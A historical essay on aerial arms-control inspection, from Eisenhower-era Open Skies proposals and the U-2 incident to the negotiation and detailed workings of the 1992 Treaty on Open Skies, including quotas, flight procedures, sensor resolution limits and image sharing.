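The Soviets still wanted their ground control posts, but without the flights. Because the host government would know exactly where the observers were, it could guess what they saw, and the posts would have been much less useful against an attack that started somewhere else. In March 1956 the Soviets proposed an agreement to reduce conventional forces, with an international body to run the posts. The proposal left out nuclear weapons.

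The Americans proposed a trial that year. Boulden describes a test area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles, roughly the size of West Virginia, which would contain a naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit but nothing sensitive. Inspectors could have practised there at little risk to either country, but they could not have learned whether an attack was coming, because anything a country wanted to hide would have been elsewhere. Gromyko objected again that the scheme involved no disarmament.

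In October 1956 Eisenhower complained to Bulganin that Moscow had rejected even Open Skies. Less than a month later, on 17 November, the Soviets said they would consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances. On their side, this zone would have covered mostly their allies' territory and little of the Soviet Union itself. The offer was still a real change, because they had previously wanted to leave photography until the end of disarmament.

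Stassen came to favour zones as well. In recommendations after June 1957, he described one that ran from about 3° to 28° east (roughly Belgium to the western Soviet Union) and from 45° north to the Arctic. Another would have covered eastern Siberia, the Arctic, the north-western United States and western Canada. He thought Moscow might accept the second, and argued that agreement to any zone would begin to open up the Soviet Union. He also hoped that the European zone would weaken Soviet control of Eastern Europe. If Soviet leaders suspected this, they had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to bombing targets.

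America's allies also objected. Tal (2008), in *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960*, traces how Stassen's ideas developed into a plan by General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, for limited inspection in Central Europe and the Arctic. West Germany and France stopped it. The West German government had long feared that any special zone around the dividing line would help make the division of Germany permanent. A European zone would also have let Washington try out inspection far from American territory while putting foreign observers over all of West Germany.

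In May 1958 the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution in the UN Security Council for an Arctic inspection zone. It complained that the zone would expose a large area of Soviet territory but very little of the United States. It also wanted American bombers to stop flying towards its borders, whereas the Americans saw inspection as a way to make those flights less alarming.

In November 1958 experts from ten countries, five from each alliance, met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of the weapons that might be used and the ways to observe them. The Soviet side offered ground posts and zones of aerial photography, but as part of a package that included cuts in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. After three years of proposals for smaller inspection zones, the two sides still disagreed about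 whether inspection or disarmament should come first. They could not agree even on an agenda, and the talks broke off in December without any joint findings.

When aerial inspection was limited to a zone, a country was safer if the zone left out its most important bases, but those were the bases its rival most needed to see. Inspection in Central Europe could have given some warning of a tank attack there, but it would not have covered bombers in Nebraska or missiles in the Urals.

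Tal gives the failed schemes some credit for moving Eisenhower away from an all-or-nothing policy and towards the partial agreements of the 1960s, beginning with the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. But that treaty succeeded by avoiding the dispute about inspection. The two sides could not agree on how to check underground tests, so they banned tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

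### Observation without consent

By then the United States had been photographing the Soviet Union for years without permission. The U-2 made its first flight over Moscow and Leningrad on 4 July 1956, and Eisenhower personally approved each mission. The CIA had hoped the aircraft would fly too high for Soviet radar to detect. The radar did detect it, but Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach it, and the Soviet government had little to gain from a protest that would have made this public.

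On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was flying from Pakistan to Norway. CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960) gives a day-by-day account of the affair. On 5 May Khrushchev announced that Soviet forces had shot down an American aircraft, but did not mention that they had the pilot. Washington said a weather plane had probably strayed across the border after its pilot had trouble with his oxygen. Two days later Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed, and displayed photographs of Soviet airfields from the plane's camera. He said he had held this back "to see what the Americans would invent".

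Eisenhower took responsibility for the U-2 flights on 11 May. He called such intelligence work distasteful but vital, blamed Soviet secrecy, and said he would renew his Open Skies proposal at the summit due to open in Paris five days later. There Khrushchev demanded that the United States condemn the flights, promise to stop them and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said he had suspended the flights and would not resume them, but refused to apologise. Khrushchev walked out and afterwards complained that Eisenhower could not bind his successor, and that nobody could build international relations on one official's term of office.

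The secret flights gave the Americans many of the photographs they had asked for in 1955, but without the Soviet representative aboard, the agreed route or the Soviet flights over the United States in return that might have made them tolerable. They were also more dangerous than announced flights, because a radar operator cannot tell whether an unidentified aircraft is carrying a camera or a bomb. After the shoot-down, the Soviet defence minister said he had ordered rocket strikes on the home base of any foreign plane that violated Soviet airspace.

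Satellites soon made such flights over the Soviet Union unnecessary, and an American satellite returned its first usable photographs of the country in August 1960. According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites later allowed the superpowers to agree on limits for missiles in fixed silos, which each side could count without the other's help. Satellites were less useful for monitoring mobile missiles, which could move at night, so the 1987 treaty needed inspectors on the ground for those.

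## From Bush's revival to a signed treaty, 1989–1992

Satellites gave Washington and Moscow much of the reassurance that Eisenhower had wanted from aircraft, but most European governments had no satellites and saw only what the superpowers chose to show them. In 1978 France unsuccessfully proposed a European system of aerial or satellite surveillance. In *Open Skies*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Dunay, Krasznai, Spitzer and colleagues (2004) found no other proposal for aerial monitoring while Leonid Brezhnev was in power (1964–1982).

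### Why Bush revived the idea

The Soviet attitude began to change at a conference on confidence-building measures in Stockholm from 1984 to 1986. Western delegations wanted to inspect large military exercises from the air and on the ground. Soviet delegates called this a legalised way to collect intelligence. Twenty days before the conference closed, the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, arrived and announced that the Soviet Union would accept both kinds of inspection. It emerged much later that he strongly opposed on-site inspection, so the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had probably overruled his generals.

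George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989, unsure how far to trust Gorbachev. In February he told Congress to take the new Soviet openness seriously but to "be realistic", according to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*. Gorbachev kept proposing cooperation while Bush waited for his officials to finish their policy reviews, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Open Skies, an American idea, came out of those reviews, and a leader who preached *glasnost* (openness) could hardly reject it.

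In a speech at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989, Bush proposed unarmed surveillance flights over the members of both alliances. He said Soviet willingness to accept them would "reveal their commitment to change". The Quantico panel had wanted a similar test in 1955, but this time Moscow was likely to pass it. In March the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had said his government would consider any form of inspection, including aerial observation, if it was reciprocal. Bush had also given so few details that accepting the idea in principle would commit the Soviets to very little, and agreeing on the terms would be a harder test.

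Bush's staff had first planned an exchange between the two superpowers. The Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, urged Bush to include their allies. Their participation would let the smaller Warsaw Pact countries act independently of Moscow and give states without satellites a way to make their own observations. The Wilson Quarterly's *Closing the Open Skies* (2021) still counted such access among the treaty's main benefits, because smaller states relied on its pictures far more than larger ones did.

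The United States had not consulted its NATO allies before the speech, and they responded coolly. It also had to consider what Warsaw Pact aircraft might see over American territory, which no arms control agreement had yet opened to general inspection. The United States had offered unlimited flights in 1955, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies now cautiously estimated that they could tolerate one flight a week, with enough notice.

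The allies then argued about who the parties would be. The United States wanted an arrangement between two blocs, while France wanted one between individual states and pointed out that some Warsaw Pact members might be more interested in flying over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. In December 1989 NATO settled on a common position closer to the American one. The allies were reluctant to change it later because it had been so hard to reach.

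### From Ottawa to Helsinki

Canada and Hungary tried the idea before anyone had agreed on rules. From 4 to 6 January 1990 they made a joint demonstration flight over Hungary in a Canadian aircraft. Hungary still belonged to the Warsaw Pact, so the flight showed that a member of one alliance would let a member of the other fly over its territory. It was a weak test of Soviet fears, since Hungary was turning towards the West and had no nuclear forces to hide. The two countries held a second trial over Canada in January 1992. In a case study of that trial, *Aerial Photography, Photogrammetry and Microwave Remote sensing Instruments in the Verification Activities*, Winkler, Krasznai and Banner suggested that such flights could also help prevent and manage crises.

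The formal talks opened in Ottawa on 12 February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell. The foreign ministers spent much of their time on German reunification. The Soviets had spent a month negotiating a joint Warsaw Pact proposal with their allies, but after presenting it they went back to their own position on several disputed points. Some of those allies began mediating between Moscow and Washington. The conference ended after two weeks with disagreement on every major issue.

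A second round began in Budapest on 23 April. The organisers had asked foreign ministers to keep 11 and 12 May free for a signing ceremony, but the delegations made little progress and left without agreeing on a date for their next meeting.

In November 1990 members of both alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limits tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO had tried and failed to include aerial inspection in it. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 weapons, including 16,400 tanks, out of the area the treaty covered. Inspectors could not follow them there, and most of the signatories had no satellites to look for them. This gave the other countries a new reason to want Open Skies flights, which would cover the whole of the Soviet Union.

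In the summer of 1991 the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote to Moscow to suggest restarting the talks. He wrote on behalf of the Western European Union, a defence organisation that the Soviets found easier to deal with than NATO. But the deadlock lasted until August, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. At a meeting in Vienna in September, the Soviet delegates had no new instructions but were so sure of getting them that they discussed compromises anyway.

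The negotiators returned to Vienna in November and had drafted about a third of the text by Christmas. The Soviet Union then dissolved, Russia took over its seat, and Belarus and Ukraine joined the talks in January. Foreign ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Peter Jones's history *Open Skies* (2014) treats the talks as the last major security negotiation between the two alliances.

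### What the negotiators disagreed about

At the Stockholm conference, NATO countries had wanted inspectors to use their own aircraft and pilots, while the Soviets insisted on the host's. The Soviets feared that a visiting aircraft would carry hidden equipment and spy on places it had not come to inspect. Neutral states offered their own aircraft as a compromise, but the Soviets refused, and the conference left each pair of states to agree on an aircraft.

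The same dispute held up the Open Skies talks until US Secretary of State James Baker and Shevardnadze reached a compromise at Irkutsk in 1990. The Soviet Union would open all its territory, and in return an observed country could insist that observers use its aircraft, known as the taxi option. The United States and others then required any such aircraft to carry every permitted sensor at full performance, so that the observed country could not limit what observers saw by supplying a poor aircraft. The treaty also lets an observing country borrow a third party's aircraft, which helps countries that have none. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had suggested sharing equipment to save money.

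The Western draft at Budapest listed many kinds of camera, as well as radar, infrared sensors, air samplers and instruments for measuring gravity and magnetic fields. The Soviets would accept only ordinary cameras and a radar with a ground resolution of 10 metres, which could not separate details closer together than that. The Soviets were behind in sensor technology and did not want a treaty that rewarded the West for being ahead. Canada tried to put the delegations on a more equal footing by commissioning technical papers for all of them.

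Baker and Shevardnadze agreed that the aircraft should be able to work in all weathers, which meant carrying radar to see through cloud. The treaty limited radar resolution to 3 metres, which is sharp enough to show buildings and ships but too coarse to pick out tanks reliably. The limit for ordinary cameras was 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The treaty also allowed infrared scanners, which the Western states wanted for the dark northern winters. Russia refused a general category of electronic cameras, because it still used film even on most of its satellites, but it accepted video cameras. This satisfied the Western states, who hoped to add better electronic cameras later.

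The negotiators could not agree on how to check that a camera was no sharper than the treaty allowed, so they left the question to the Consultative Commission. This body, made up of all the parties, met in Vienna and began work after the signing.

The American government had mainly considered how many flights it could tolerate over its territory. At the Budapest talks, it became clear that every other party, including the Soviet Union's allies, mostly wanted to fly over the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union dissolved, almost everyone wanted flights over Russia and Ukraine.

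The treaty gives each party a passive quota (the number of flights it must accept each year) and an active quota (the number it may make). The United States has a passive quota of 42 flights a year, as do Russia and Belarus together. These are the largest passive quotas, and they are somewhat below the one flight a week that American officials had thought tolerable. Each party may in principle make as many flights as it must accept, but the parties still had to share out flights to the popular destinations. France and Germany designed ways for groups of states to pool flights, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg chose to count as one party for this purpose. Georgia, Iceland and Portugal did not ask for any flights of their own.

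NATO's proposal closed no areas to observation flights. The Soviets wanted to exclude some areas for national security and to close others temporarily, such as training grounds and space launch sites. They later asked that aircraft stay above 10,000 metres over nuclear power stations, chemical plants and densely populated areas. Even their allies would not support closing areas for national security.

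The Soviets also wanted flights over foreign military bases in countries outside the treaty, such as the American bases in the Philippines. Bulganin had made a similar complaint in 1955. The Americans refused, and the host countries might not have agreed anyway. Dunay and colleagues suspect the demand may have come from Soviet officials who opposed Open Skies altogether.

Under the settlement, a party can restrict flights for safety but not for national security. The State Department repeated this point four times in its explanation of the treaty to the Senate. For Moscow, the chance to fly over the United States and Canada made up for opening Siberia and the Soviet Far East.

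The Soviets demanded equal access to information from the start. This was unusual for a government that had long defended secrecy, but it suited a country with weaker sensors. NATO countries at first resisted sharing their raw data but later gave way, and any party can now buy a copy of the pictures from any flight. Small states benefited greatly from this rule, because a state with only a few flights a year could also see what everyone else had photographed.

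### Hungary and Romania make their own agreement

Hungary and Romania signed a bilateral Open Skies agreement on 11 May 1991, ten months before the larger treaty. The two countries' relations had long been strained over the large Hungarian minority in Romania, and in March 1990 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians had fought in the Transylvanian city of Târgu Mureș. According to WordDisk's *Open Skies Treaty between Hungary and Romania*, the two countries made the agreement mainly to show that their relations were stable after this violence.

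Romania proposed a bilateral Open Skies agreement to Hungary soon after the Budapest conference. Hungary first hoped to revive the multilateral talks and did not agree to negotiate until January 1991. The two delegations started from the unfinished Budapest draft and wrote the whole agreement, including eight annexes, in less than six days.

Each country may make four flights a year over the other, for up to three hours or 1,200 kilometres. The text, sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 21 May 1991* (Erdos and Munteanu, 1991), requires 24 hours' notice and exempts only airspace that is hazardous to aircraft. The visiting country chooses whether to use its own aircraft or the host's, whereas the larger treaty gives this choice to the host. The text does not limit how sharp the pictures may be. A double camera exposes two identical films, and each country keeps one.

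Hungary and Romania held a trial flight on 29 June 1991 and invited observers from all the countries in the multilateral talks. A Romanian aircraft photographed a military college and an abandoned Soviet airfield in Hungary, then an ammunition depot and other sites in Romania. Low cloud over Romania forced the crew down to between 200 and 250 metres, where the camera could pick out details of 2 to 3 centimetres. Navigation was poor, and the aircraft had to pass over some sites as many as four times, which the agreement would not allow on a real flight.

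By the end of 1998 the two countries had made more than 30 flights under the agreement, each costing Hungary about €5,000. Dunay and colleagues credit the flights with helping to improve relations. Márton Krasznai, who co-wrote their book, was a Hungarian diplomat at the time, so he was not a neutral judge. Both governments also wanted to impress the West. Still, the agreement shows that two suspicious neighbours with little money could run such a scheme for years.

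The bilateral agreement gave the other delegations a working example, but the attempted coup in Moscow probably did more to restart the talks. Krasznai (1992) gives the agreement more credit in his title, *A bilateral accord that helped resume the Open Skies Conference*.

### Why agreement was possible this time

The simplest explanation is that the political conflict had ended, and the timing supports it. The Irkutsk bargain settled the most sensitive questions in 1990, but the talks remained stuck until the coup failed in August 1991. NATO had also softened its position by then, but the Soviet delegates expected new instructions because the balance of power in Moscow had changed. Some of the design, such as the host representative on every flight, was already in the American outline of August 1955.

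The Soviets accepted aerial inspection in 1986, well before the Cold War ended, and suspicion outlasted the Cold War. Many Russian officers still regarded the flights as espionage in the 1990s. Their opposition and a long quarrel between President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament delayed ratification until 2001. The treaty's design had to satisfy such officers, and according to Dunay and colleagues, the taxi option was decisive in winning over the Soviet military. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, points to other rules that make the flights less intrusive, including the limit on camera sharpness and a delay of about 24 hours between the disclosure of a route and the flight. The delay gives a host time to hide movable equipment. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the designers had reduced the security cost of being observed, but observers saw somewhat less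 as a result.

Moscow also had more to gain than in 1955. The photographs would now help monitor actual limits on weapons, which the Soviets had wanted from the beginning. An analysis prepared for the Russian parliament before ratification called the treaty advantageous because it would partly offset the West's superiority in gathering information. Being photographed was probably also less of a risk than before, because American satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for about thirty years and aerial pictures would have added less to a list of targets.

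The Hungarian–Romanian agreement suggests that many of the treaty's restrictions were a response more to unequal technology than to hostility. Hungary and Romania mistrusted each other, but they had similar equipment and managed without a limit on image sharpness or a host's right to choose the aircraft. The Soviet Union, by contrast, faced opponents with much better sensors.

Political change was probably necessary, since the bargain at Irkutsk had not produced a treaty on its own. Even with that change, Moscow's military would have had the same reason to object in 1992 as in 1955 if visitors could have brought their own aircraft and any cameras they liked.

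## How the treaty works: quotas, notice, sensors and shared pictures

The restrictions that won over the Soviet military are spread across the treaty's nineteen articles and twelve annexes. The articles, in Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), set out each party's rights. The annexes, reproduced in Likumi.lv's *Treaty on Open Skies*, are so detailed that they specify the size (18 by 24 centimetres) of the photographs a party must send of each sensor before others come to examine it. Most of this detail helps two governments that may not trust each other complete a flight without improvising.

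### Who may fly where

At signature the parties' passive quotas, the flights they must accept, came to 225 a year.

| Passive quota | Parties |
|---|---|
| 42 | United States; Russia and Belarus together |
| 12 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| 7 | Norway |
| 6 | Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together; Denmark; Poland; Romania |
| 4 | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Spain |
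| 2 | Portugal |

A party's active quota, the number of flights it may make over other states, cannot exceed its passive quota, the number it must accept over its own territory. Within any pair of states, each has the right to make the same number of flights over the other.

Another rule prevents a single state from using up a small country's quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Spain must accept four flights, so no one state can make more than two of them. A state may also use no more than half of its own active quota on one country. The treaty's first allocation exceeds this limit if only the allocated flights are counted, because it gave the United States nine flights, eight of them over Russia and Belarus. The negotiators presumably based the limit on the largest quota a state could hold.

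The parties started at 75 per cent of the full quotas, rounded down. For Russia and Belarus that meant at most 31 flights a year instead of 42. The flights listed for them in the treaty add up to 28, though Dunay and colleagues give the maximum of 31 as the number the two had to accept at first. All nine of the flights available over Ukraine were allocated, which probably explains why the United States and Canada had to share one, as did Italy and Turkey. The United States could have received 31 flights but was due only four, all by Russia and Belarus. No NATO member had asked to fly over another.

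The reduced quotas applied until the end of 2005, but the parties could renegotiate the allocation every year. Any party that wants a change must name the states it wishes to fly over by 1 October. If the requests to fly over a state fit within its passive quota, the parties grant them all. Otherwise, the interested governments must reach an agreement, which goes to the Consultative Commission for approval. If they can't agree on a party's flights within three weeks, that party keeps the previous year's allocation, so on paper a government can't stop the flights by refusing to agree to a change.

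By 1 November, the parties announce how many flights they plan for each quarter of the next year. A state does not have to host two visits at once, and no more than 16 flights over it may be planned for any quarter. If governments want the same dates and cannot agree, they draw lots.

The treaty also limits the length of each flight, depending on where it starts. The limit is 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka, near Moscow, 6,500 from Magadan in the Russian Far East, 4,900 from Washington and 860 from Budapest. Every point on a country's mainland must lie within 35 per cent of the maximum flight distance from a designated airfield, so an aircraft can reach any point and return using at most 70 per cent of its permitted distance. Without this rule, a large country could keep much of its territory out of range by offering airfields in only one corner.

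### From notice to take-off

Suppose Germany wanted to fly over western Russia from Kubinka while both countries were parties to the treaty. The times in this timetable are invented, but the intervals between them come from the treaty.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Germany notifies Russia and all other parties, 72 hours before arrival |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Latest time for Russia to acknowledge the notice |
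| Thursday, 09:00 | The German aircraft lands at Kubinka |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Germany hands over its mission plan; Russian inspectors start work |
| Thursday, 14:00 | Latest time for Russia to accept the plan or propose changes |
| Thursday, 18:00 | Latest time for agreement on the plan; the inspection ends |
| Friday, 10:00 | Earliest take-off, 24 hours after Germany handed over the plan |
| Next Monday, 09:00 | Latest end of the flight, 96 hours after arrival |

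The notice includes the names and passport numbers of the visitors, the aircraft they are bringing and the approximate distance they want to fly, but not the route. The visitors must come from a list of at most 400 people that Germany has already circulated, and Russia has had 30 days to object to any of them. Those it accepts have diplomatic immunity during their work.

The notice period allows a host to suspend sensitive exercises, as the Congressional Research Service (2016) noted. In this example, Russia knows for 97 hours that an aircraft is coming but knows the route for only the last 24. For the first three days, it would have to hide everything it cared about within the aircraft's range. Once it has seen the plan, it can move a few missile launchers under a roof, but it would find it much harder to hide a division massing near a border. The notice period therefore hinders a search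 for a few mobile weapons more than it hinders warning of a large attack.

When the aircraft lands, officials from both countries check that covers are in place over the sensor openings. The covers can be removed only from outside, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way in.

Russia may then send up to ten inspectors aboard for as long as eight hours to confirm that the sensors match those the parties have approved and that nothing else is hidden in the aircraft. The inspectors may use X-ray and ultrasound equipment and a borescope, a thin probe for looking into closed spaces. In June 1992 the Consultative Commission added a volt-ohm meter to the permitted equipment. The decision appears in *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002), an issue of Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series. The Germans check every tool the inspectors bring aboard against a list and may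 refuse to fly if they are not satisfied that everything has been taken off.

If the inspectors still doubt a sensor, they can ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a test target on the ground. Germany then gets up to 24 more hours to complete its visit, so Russia can't use the demonstration to take up Germany's time.

### The route and the host's objections

The German mission plan can include any point in Russia. The aircraft must fly straight between the points on its route, and unless Russia agrees, it may not circle or cross the same point twice. The crew therefore sees most places only once and cannot wait over a site for something to happen. The aircraft must also stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty, a rule that later caused a dispute between Russia and Georgia.

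Russia can propose changes to the plan only if the weather makes the flight unsafe, an airfield is unusable, or the plan breaks the treaty's planning rules. National security is not a permitted reason, even over military installations. Russia's changes may not put any point out of view, even in airspace that a country normally closes because of a danger such as artillery fire. In that case the host must explain the danger and then stop the activity, help work around it, or offer a different height, route or time.

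A host can still obstruct a flight. If the two sides have not agreed on a plan eight hours after Germany submitted it, Germany can only go home. The visit then counts against neither country's quota, but Germany gets no pictures. Russia can also prohibit a flight that would break the treaty, or one whose crew arrives more than 24 hours late. Whichever side calls off the flight must send all the parties a written explanation within seven days. This makes obstruction visible, which may deter a government that cares about its reputation, but nobody can order the flight to go ahead.

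### In the air and in the darkroom

Germany must carry two Russian flight monitors and an interpreter, plus one more monitor for each sensor control station. For a small aircraft on a short flight, two monitors and the interpreter are enough. The monitors may move around the aircraft, including the flight deck, watch the instruments and listen to the radio. They may warn the crew if it is leaving the agreed route, and their chief may talk to Russian air traffic control, but the pilot keeps sole authority over safety.

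The flight has priority over ordinary air traffic. The crew may leave the route because of bad weather, a technical fault, a medical emergency or an instruction from air traffic control. If the detour takes the aircraft more than 50 kilometres off course, Russia can prohibit the use of all sensors beyond that limit. The crew may not transmit pictures during the flight or record radio and other electronic signals, and the aircraft may not carry equipment for doing so. This ban rules out much of the information an ordinary spy plane would be sent to collect.

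After the plane lands, the two sides seal the film in containers in each other's presence. The German team normally has to leave Russia within 24 hours. Before it goes, both governments sign a mission report giving the route, the weather, and when and where each sensor was working. Germany must send the report to every other party within seven days of leaving, so they all know what pictures exist.

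Germany has ten days after its departure to develop the film at home. A laboratory arranged by Russia would have three days. In either case, two officials from the other country may watch each step with thermometers, stopwatches and litmus paper. The laboratory first develops a test strip with 21 shades of grey to show that its chemicals and machines work properly. The officials can also check that the laboratory washes and fixes the film well enough for permanent archiving.

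The Commission's first decision, as printed in the Tractatenblad, limits what a host can charge a visitor. The visitor pays for fuel at the lowest commercial price at Cologne airport, wherever it refuels. The host can charge no more than 75 ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro) a day for a visitor's food and lodging, and cannot charge landing fees. Without such rules, a host could have discouraged flights by overcharging for them.

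### The taxi option

Russia could also have used the taxi option and made Germany fly in a Russian aircraft. A host has seven days after receiving each quarter's schedule to say which flights it will supply the aircraft for. The Congressional Research Service reports that the observing state usually brings its own aircraft.

When the aircraft is Russian, it is the Germans who have to worry about the equipment, so they may bring up to five inspectors to check the sensors. They may not search the rest of the aircraft, presumably because Russia has no reason to smuggle spying equipment over its own territory. German representatives ride along and direct the sensors, or operate them personally if they gave notice beforehand.

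The host must provide the full set of sensors and an aircraft that can fly at least half of the planned distance without refuelling. Until the end of 2005, a host needed to provide only one panoramic camera or a pair of ordinary framing cameras. If a sensor is faulty, the Germans can accept a substitute, wait for a repair, fly anyway or leave without losing any of their quota.

The visitor still depends on an aircraft that the host maintains, and the host could cause a delay by letting the aircraft break down. If the visitor gives up because of the breakdown, it keeps its quota but loses a week's work.

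### What the sensors may see

The treaty allows four kinds of sensor, each with a limit on its ground resolution. The descriptions of what the sensors show come from Dunay and colleagues.

| Sensor | Sharpest permitted resolution | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras and video cameras | 30 centimetres | Land vehicles and their general type; military buildings |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Heat from vehicles and factories, by day or night |
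| Synthetic aperture radar | 3 metres | Buildings, airports and ships, even through cloud |

All of this equipment must be commercially available to all the parties. The rule prevents a technologically advanced state from using a secret military sensor, even one that meets the resolution limit, and lets the other parties buy the same equipment. Until 2006, the parties could use infrared scanners only if the two states involved in a flight agreed.

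The negotiators chose a resolution of 30 centimetres so that analysts could identify major weapons but not study them closely. Seen from above, a tank hull about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide spans some 23 by 12 units of 30 centimetres, which is enough to recognise its shape and count it. A person spans fewer than two units, so the picture may show that someone is there but little else. A sharper camera would still miss what is under a roof, and a single pass records only what was there at that moment.

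The pictures can still contain more information than the resolution limit suggests. Crews routinely take overlapping photographs that analysts can view in stereo to measure an object's height. Infrared images can show which vehicles have recently been running. For warning of an attack, this may matter more than extra sharpness, because an airfield full of parked aircraft looks much the same in an ordinary photograph whether or not they are about to leave.

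In 2004 the best commercial satellites had a resolution of 60 centimetres, and the cameras on observation flights were clearly better. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later compared the treaty's limit with commercial satellite pictures at 25 centimetres. The aircraft's advantage was much larger in infrared. Dunay and colleagues estimated that a satellite would need a mirror at least 5 metres across to match the treaty's infrared limit of 50 centimetres.

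### How height enforces the limit

A resolution limit is hard to enforce by looking at a camera, because the same camera takes sharper pictures from lower down. The treaty gets around this by giving each film camera a minimum height. If a camera can just separate details 20 centimetres apart from 1,000 metres, each detail it can separate from twice that height is twice as large. It reaches 30 centimetres at

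1,000 × 30/20 = 1,500 metres,

and it may not operate any lower.

To find a camera's minimum height, the state that owns the aircraft flies it over a target of black and white bars on the ground. The bars are grouped by width, and the resolution is the width of the narrowest bars an analyst can tell apart on the negative.

Contrast complicates the measurement, because stark black and white bars are easier to separate than a green vehicle on grass. A camera would therefore look sharper in the test than it would be over a real military base. The Commission's third decision corrects for this. For each pass over the target, it calculates

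*H*min = *H* × (30/*L*) × (0.4/*K*)^0.45,

where *H* is the height of the aircraft in metres and *L* is the resolution measured from that height in centimetres. *K* measures the contrast of the bars in the picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.4 is the contrast at which the parties agreed to define the limit. The certified minimum height is the average from at least five passes.

If the bars appear with a contrast of 0.4, the last factor is 1 and the camera in the example has a minimum height of 1,500 metres. If they appear with a contrast of 0.6, the last factor is about 0.83 and the minimum falls to about 1,250 metres. Stronger contrast makes the bars easier to resolve, so a camera that needs it to resolve 20 centimetres will show less detail in ordinary objects, and the aircraft may fly lower before the pictures become too sharp.

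Pilots also need to convert height above the ground into an altitude they can read from their instruments. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) covers this conversion. Over land 400 metres above sea level, for example, a camera with a minimum height of 1,500 metres must fly at an altitude of at least 1,900 metres.

This makes the limit fairly easy to police during a flight. The Russian monitors can watch the aircraft's height, without having to judge the quality of a German lens or see a picture. The crew must also record the height, position and time with the film, so anyone who receives a copy can check them later. If an emergency forces the aircraft to descend, the host may prohibit the use of any sensor that would be below its minimum height.

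Under these rules, a better camera must fly higher, so its pictures are no sharper. A camera that resolves 10 centimetres from 1,000 metres, for example, must stay above 3,000 metres. It can photograph a wider strip of ground from there, but more cloud may get in the way. The rule therefore removes much of the advantage of better optics, which had worried the Soviets during the negotiations, without requiring everyone to use the same camera.

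All this depends on an honest test, so every party may take part when another certifies a new type of aircraft and its sensors. The state that owns the aircraft gives 60 days' notice and normally receives up to 40 visitors, with no more than four from any one country. They may spend three eight-hour periods examining the aircraft on the ground before the test flight. States that stay away cannot challenge the result. The aircraft may not make observation flights until the participants agree on the certification report, so a single participant can block a rival's new aircraft for any reason.

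### Who gets the pictures

The host always receives a copy of what the visitor photographed. If the crew exposes one film, the visitor keeps the original negative and the host may have a duplicate made directly from it. If the crew exposes two films in identical cameras, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses which one to take, so the side that supplied it has no reason to favour one film over the other.

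Any other party that wants to buy a duplicate must identify the flight, the sensor and the part of the flight it wants, and tell the observed party about the request. The buyer and seller agree on what the Commission calls a "fair and reasonable price". The parties may use the pictures only for the purposes of the treaty, which include promoting openness, monitoring arms control agreements and preventing conflict. This restriction seems hard to enforce once an intelligence service has a copy.

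Sharing makes the pictures more useful as evidence. If Germany claimed to have found a hidden tank depot in Russia, Russia could check the claim against its own copy of the pictures, and so could Poland or Canada. A government that based the same claim on spy satellite pictures would have to either release secret material or ask others to trust it. But sharing also means that a flight by one friendly neighbour exposes the host's photographed sites to every party.

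### The Consultative Commission

The Consultative Commission normally holds at least four sessions a year, and any party can call an extra session, which must open within 15 days. The chair rotates among the countries in French alphabetical order. The proceedings are confidential unless the parties decide otherwise.

The Commission can consider complaints about compliance, settle questions of interpretation and admit new members. It also approves the annual distribution of flights and decides how the parties share costs and data. It may improve the permitted sensors or add new kinds without amending the treaty. An amendment needs the approval of every party and then national ratification, which could take years even for a change as minor as a new type of camera.

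The Commission can also handle requests for extra flights from international organisations that work to prevent conflict or manage crises. The state being overflown must consent, and the flight does not count against any quota. Two parties can arrange extra flights between themselves on the same terms. In a crisis, a state can therefore invite observers to see that it is not preparing an attack, without waiting for its rival's next scheduled visit. This is close to what Schelling had hoped inspection might offer.

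The Commission decides everything by consensus, defined as the absence of any objection. A small state has the same veto as the United States, and no majority can impose new duties on a party. But a government accused of breaking the rules can also block a finding against it. The treaty provides no arbitrator for such disputes and no penalty for the loser, so a party with a complaint can only use diplomacy or restrict flights in return.

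A veto over the distribution of flights does less harm than a veto over membership. If one party blocks a new distribution, the old one is supposed to continue, but one party can keep an applicant out indefinitely.

### Leaving the treaty

The treaty has no expiry date, but any party can leave on six months' notice without giving a reason. The depositaries, Canada and Hungary, must call a conference of the parties between 30 and 60 days after receiving the notice to consider the effects of the withdrawal. The conference can try to change the departing government's mind but cannot stop it from leaving.

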